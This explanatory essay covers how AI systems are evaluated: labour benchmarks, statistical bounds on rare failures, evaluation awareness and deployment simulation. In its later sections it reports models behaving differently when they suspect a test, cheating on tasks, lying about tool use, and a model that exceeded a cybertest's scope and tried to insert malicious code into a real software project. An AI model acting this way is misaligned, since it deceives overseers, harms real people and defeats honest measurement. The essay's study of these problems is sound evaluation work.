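Some researchers try to narrow the gap between benchmarks and real work by building benchmarks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare an AI system's work with a professional's, but their results have differed widely. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites a GDPval result in which GPT-5.2 matched or beat human workers 74.9% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 did so on 2.5% of projects.

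Much of this difference probably comes from task selection. GDPval covers fields of work chosen by their share of the economy, and its tasks, such as writing and administration, are common to many professions. The Remote Labor Index consists of entire freelance projects, many in design, architecture, video or audio. Its graders also judge whether a client would accept the whole delivery, so the two percentages measure different things.

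To collect the projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, including the clients' instructions and files. They also added some projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects, which had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

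Three people compare each AI delivery with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because almost every delivery failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The judges' consistency will be easier to assess now that systems succeed more often.

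The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, jobs whose results take time to appear, and jobs that are hard to judge in a web browser, such as server-side web programming. A system could therefore complete every project in the index and still be poor at tutoring or project management.

In October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' deliveries were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

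The increase came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. For the July results, the agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed each delivery as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this feedback improved the results, but does not report how much of the increase it caused.

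The center also tested whether an AI judge could replace human judges. It adjusted the AI judge so that its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' rate of about 3%, then applied it to two new models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its correction, which was based on older systems, no longer worked for the new models. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Such a correction can therefore fail when new systems produce work that looks better on the surface.

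On the Remote Labor Index, the time a job took a professional did not help predict whether agents would succeed. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that they fall. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing a piece of music.

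Like most benchmark results, the percentage of jobs completed is also a poor guide to whether a system will do the same job well twice. Perrett and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex write a program 20 times for one data-analysis problem from a 2016 competition between statisticians. Three programs did not run, and five more gave wildly wrong results, two of them off by over 100 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries. A user who ran the system once on this problem would have had a 40% chance of getting an unusable program, though results from a single problem can't refute a GDPval average.

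The right sample of jobs depends on what the user wants to predict. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers evaluate AI on over 3,000 tasks from across the labour market. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, chose 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. They criticize GDPval for choosing fields by economic size. Their sample is useful to a buyer in one of those fields, but it can't be used to estimate AI's success across the whole economy.

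An employer can avoid part of the sampling problem by testing systems on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this with tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's overall ability index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

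A system can satisfy most of a job's requirements and still not deliver work that an employer would accept, so a score of 65% on such criteria doesn't mean that the system completed 65% of the jobs. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organization, and an employer with different work would need its own test. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing one.

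## Rare failures and tests that a system can recognise

Employers who test a system on their own work can still miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 jobs. In safety testing, such failures can matter more than average performance, because one dangerous instruction may do more harm than thousands of misread invoices. A test with no failures can mislead because it contains too few cases or because the system recognizes the test and behaves differently. Adding more cases of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

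### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

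p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

At a failure rate of 0.3%, a system would fail 30,000 times in 10 million uses. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since a system that never fails would produce the same test result. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million trials without a failure.

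The rule assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the same mix of cases as real use. If the 1,000 prompts are ten close copies of each of 100 originals, they may provide no more information than 100 prompts, which would raise the bound to 3%. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it catches only half, the bound for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%.

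### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three ignores how close the system came to failing. A language model that refuses a harmful request once might comply on one attempt in 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and use the highest ones in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment:

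1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the model's word probabilities.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest represents the riskiest query in 1,000, the second highest the riskiest in 500, and so on. Fit a straight line to them, where ψ(n) is the expected score of the riskiest query in *n*:

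   ψ(n) = A + B × ln n

4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability:

   p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow this pattern, which is named after the statistician Emil Gumbel.

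On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 0.1%, the factor is 0.75. The last three rows of the table are forecasts.

| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
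| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The same line can be used to forecast the share of queries above a chosen danger level, or the chance of at least one failure when each query is asked once:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one query produces a rare behavior can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of producing the behavior, the overall chance is 86%.

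### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. In their first experiment, the risk was that four Anthropic models from 2024 or earlier would give out harmful chemical or biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is.

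The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

A second experiment tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 5 points overall, but 14 points when no instruction in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

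Several things can break the forecast:

- **Luck in the sample.** The line depends on only ten scores, so another test of the same size could give a different slope.
- **A kind of query the test never drew.** If one query in 50,000 belongs to an unusual group that nearly always causes failure, a line fitted to 1,000 ordinary queries won't predict it.
- **A change in use.** The experiments drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same pool, while real attackers adapt and real users find new purposes.
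- **Too few samples per query.** A query with a one in 10,000 chance of failure will usually show none in 100 answers, so it gets an estimate of zero and has no score.

The experiments also covered at most about a thousandfold increase in queries. A company that tests 1,000 queries and then serves billions would have to extend the line much further than anyone has checked. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that this error grew the further they extrapolated.

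### How evaluation awareness biases a failure rate

Both methods assume that a system treats a test query as it would treat the same query in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

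The bias depends on both. Let *g* be the share of test runs in which the system suspects a test, and *h* the share of real uses in which it does. If it fails at rate *f₁* when it suspects a test and *f₀* when it doesn't, and nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

measured rate − real rate = (g − h) × (f₁ − f₀)

For example, a system might treat 90% of test runs and 5% of real uses as tests, and fail in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 5% of the others. The test would measure a failure rate of 1.4%, while the rate in real use would be 4.8%. A million more trials would only narrow the margin of error around 1.4%.

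The bias disappears if the system is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior. High awareness therefore shows that a test could be biased, but not by how much or in which direction.

### What tests of awareness have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a system acts as its developers intend. This suggests that *g* was high, although a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it. The figure gives no information about *f₁* or *f₀*.

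Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring how test awareness affects behaviour. According to cheema, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts had internal signs that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

Researchers can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by changing that awareness and keeping everything else the same. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing awareness made covert harmful behavior more common, while adding it made such behavior rarer. More recently, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line telling models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude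 Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task designed to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

### A replay in which awareness mattered less

Evidence on the other side comes from an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

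AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in a closed environment and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the possibility that the model attacked only because it thought its targets were part of the simulation.

A model may not believe such a statement. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

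For this behavior, *f₁* and *f₀* may therefore have been close, in which case the model's suspicion was no reason to discount the failures. The results for the newer Claude models are harder to interpret, because these models attacked less often in the replay but their output also more often included statements that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. Comparing old and new models can't settle this, because training and awareness changed at the same time.

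### When a test makes a system look worse

Awareness of being tested can also make a system look less safe than it is in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests.

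Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for made a large one. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

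This may help explain why a single line changed Fable 5.2's behavior. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned a benchmark and hinted that its purpose was to measure behavior. The two experiments used different models and tasks, however, so the explanation is only a guess. An evaluator who knows that a model suspects a test also needs to know what the model thinks the test is for to tell whether to adjust the model's failure rate up or down.

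### Evaluations built from real conversations

Another approach is to make the test so similar to real use that the system is no more suspicious in one than in the other. OpenAI researchers described an early version in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it further and compared its forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5-series models came out. The method works as follows:

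1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, using only people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, then use a language model to count each known kind. The share of replies with a given kind is the forecast.
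5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The simulated conversations resembled real use much more closely than traditional tests did. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. If these figures reflect how often the model itself classifies a conversation as a test, *g* and *h* are almost equal and the bias is small, however it behaves when it does so. The match may not last, since SEIKOURI reports that OpenAI finds more awareness of testing in each new generation of its models.

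### How the forecasts compared with real rates

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior. The table gives four of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
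| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so even a forecast that assumes no change can correlate highly with the real rates. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates. By the main scoring rule, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change.

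The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

Williams and colleagues froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime, but before looking at the real outcomes. They then reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations to find the source of the errors. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, and without those differences the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error.

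Outside researchers can use public conversations instead of the private ones they can't access. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.8 with recent OpenAI data.

### New features and rare harms

Old conversations can't contain requests for a feature that didn't exist yet. If a new model can control a user's computer for the first time, the simulation will mostly test it on what people asked of its predecessor. The main study also left out business accounts, file attachments and coding agents, so the accounting office could learn little from it about failures on uploaded invoices.

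Agents pose a further difficulty because their actions change files and other systems. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses of the unreleased model's tools. The second model had access to the original conversation, copies of the code and records of past tool responses. A detector mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This test covered coding work by OpenAI staff, and other kinds of work may be harder to imitate.

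Sample size is again a problem for rare harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers' search for new kinds of misbehavior in roughly 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 had a detection threshold of about 0.003%. This threshold is nearly seven times the limit from the rule of three because they assumed that the search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A misbehavior just below the threshold could occur almost 290 times in 10 million replies.

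Graders can also miss failures, especially deception that is visible only in a model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If graders catch a smaller share of failures in newer models, the measured failure rates will be too low even when the conversations are representative.

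OpenAI still considers traditional tests the better choice for rare but severe harms. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose all failures occur within a risky 1% of conversations, and one in 100,000 of those fails. A million simulated conversations from that group would contain about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 1% would give an overall rate of about one in 10 million. The estimate would miss any failures outside the group, so the evaluator has to know in advance which conversations are risky.
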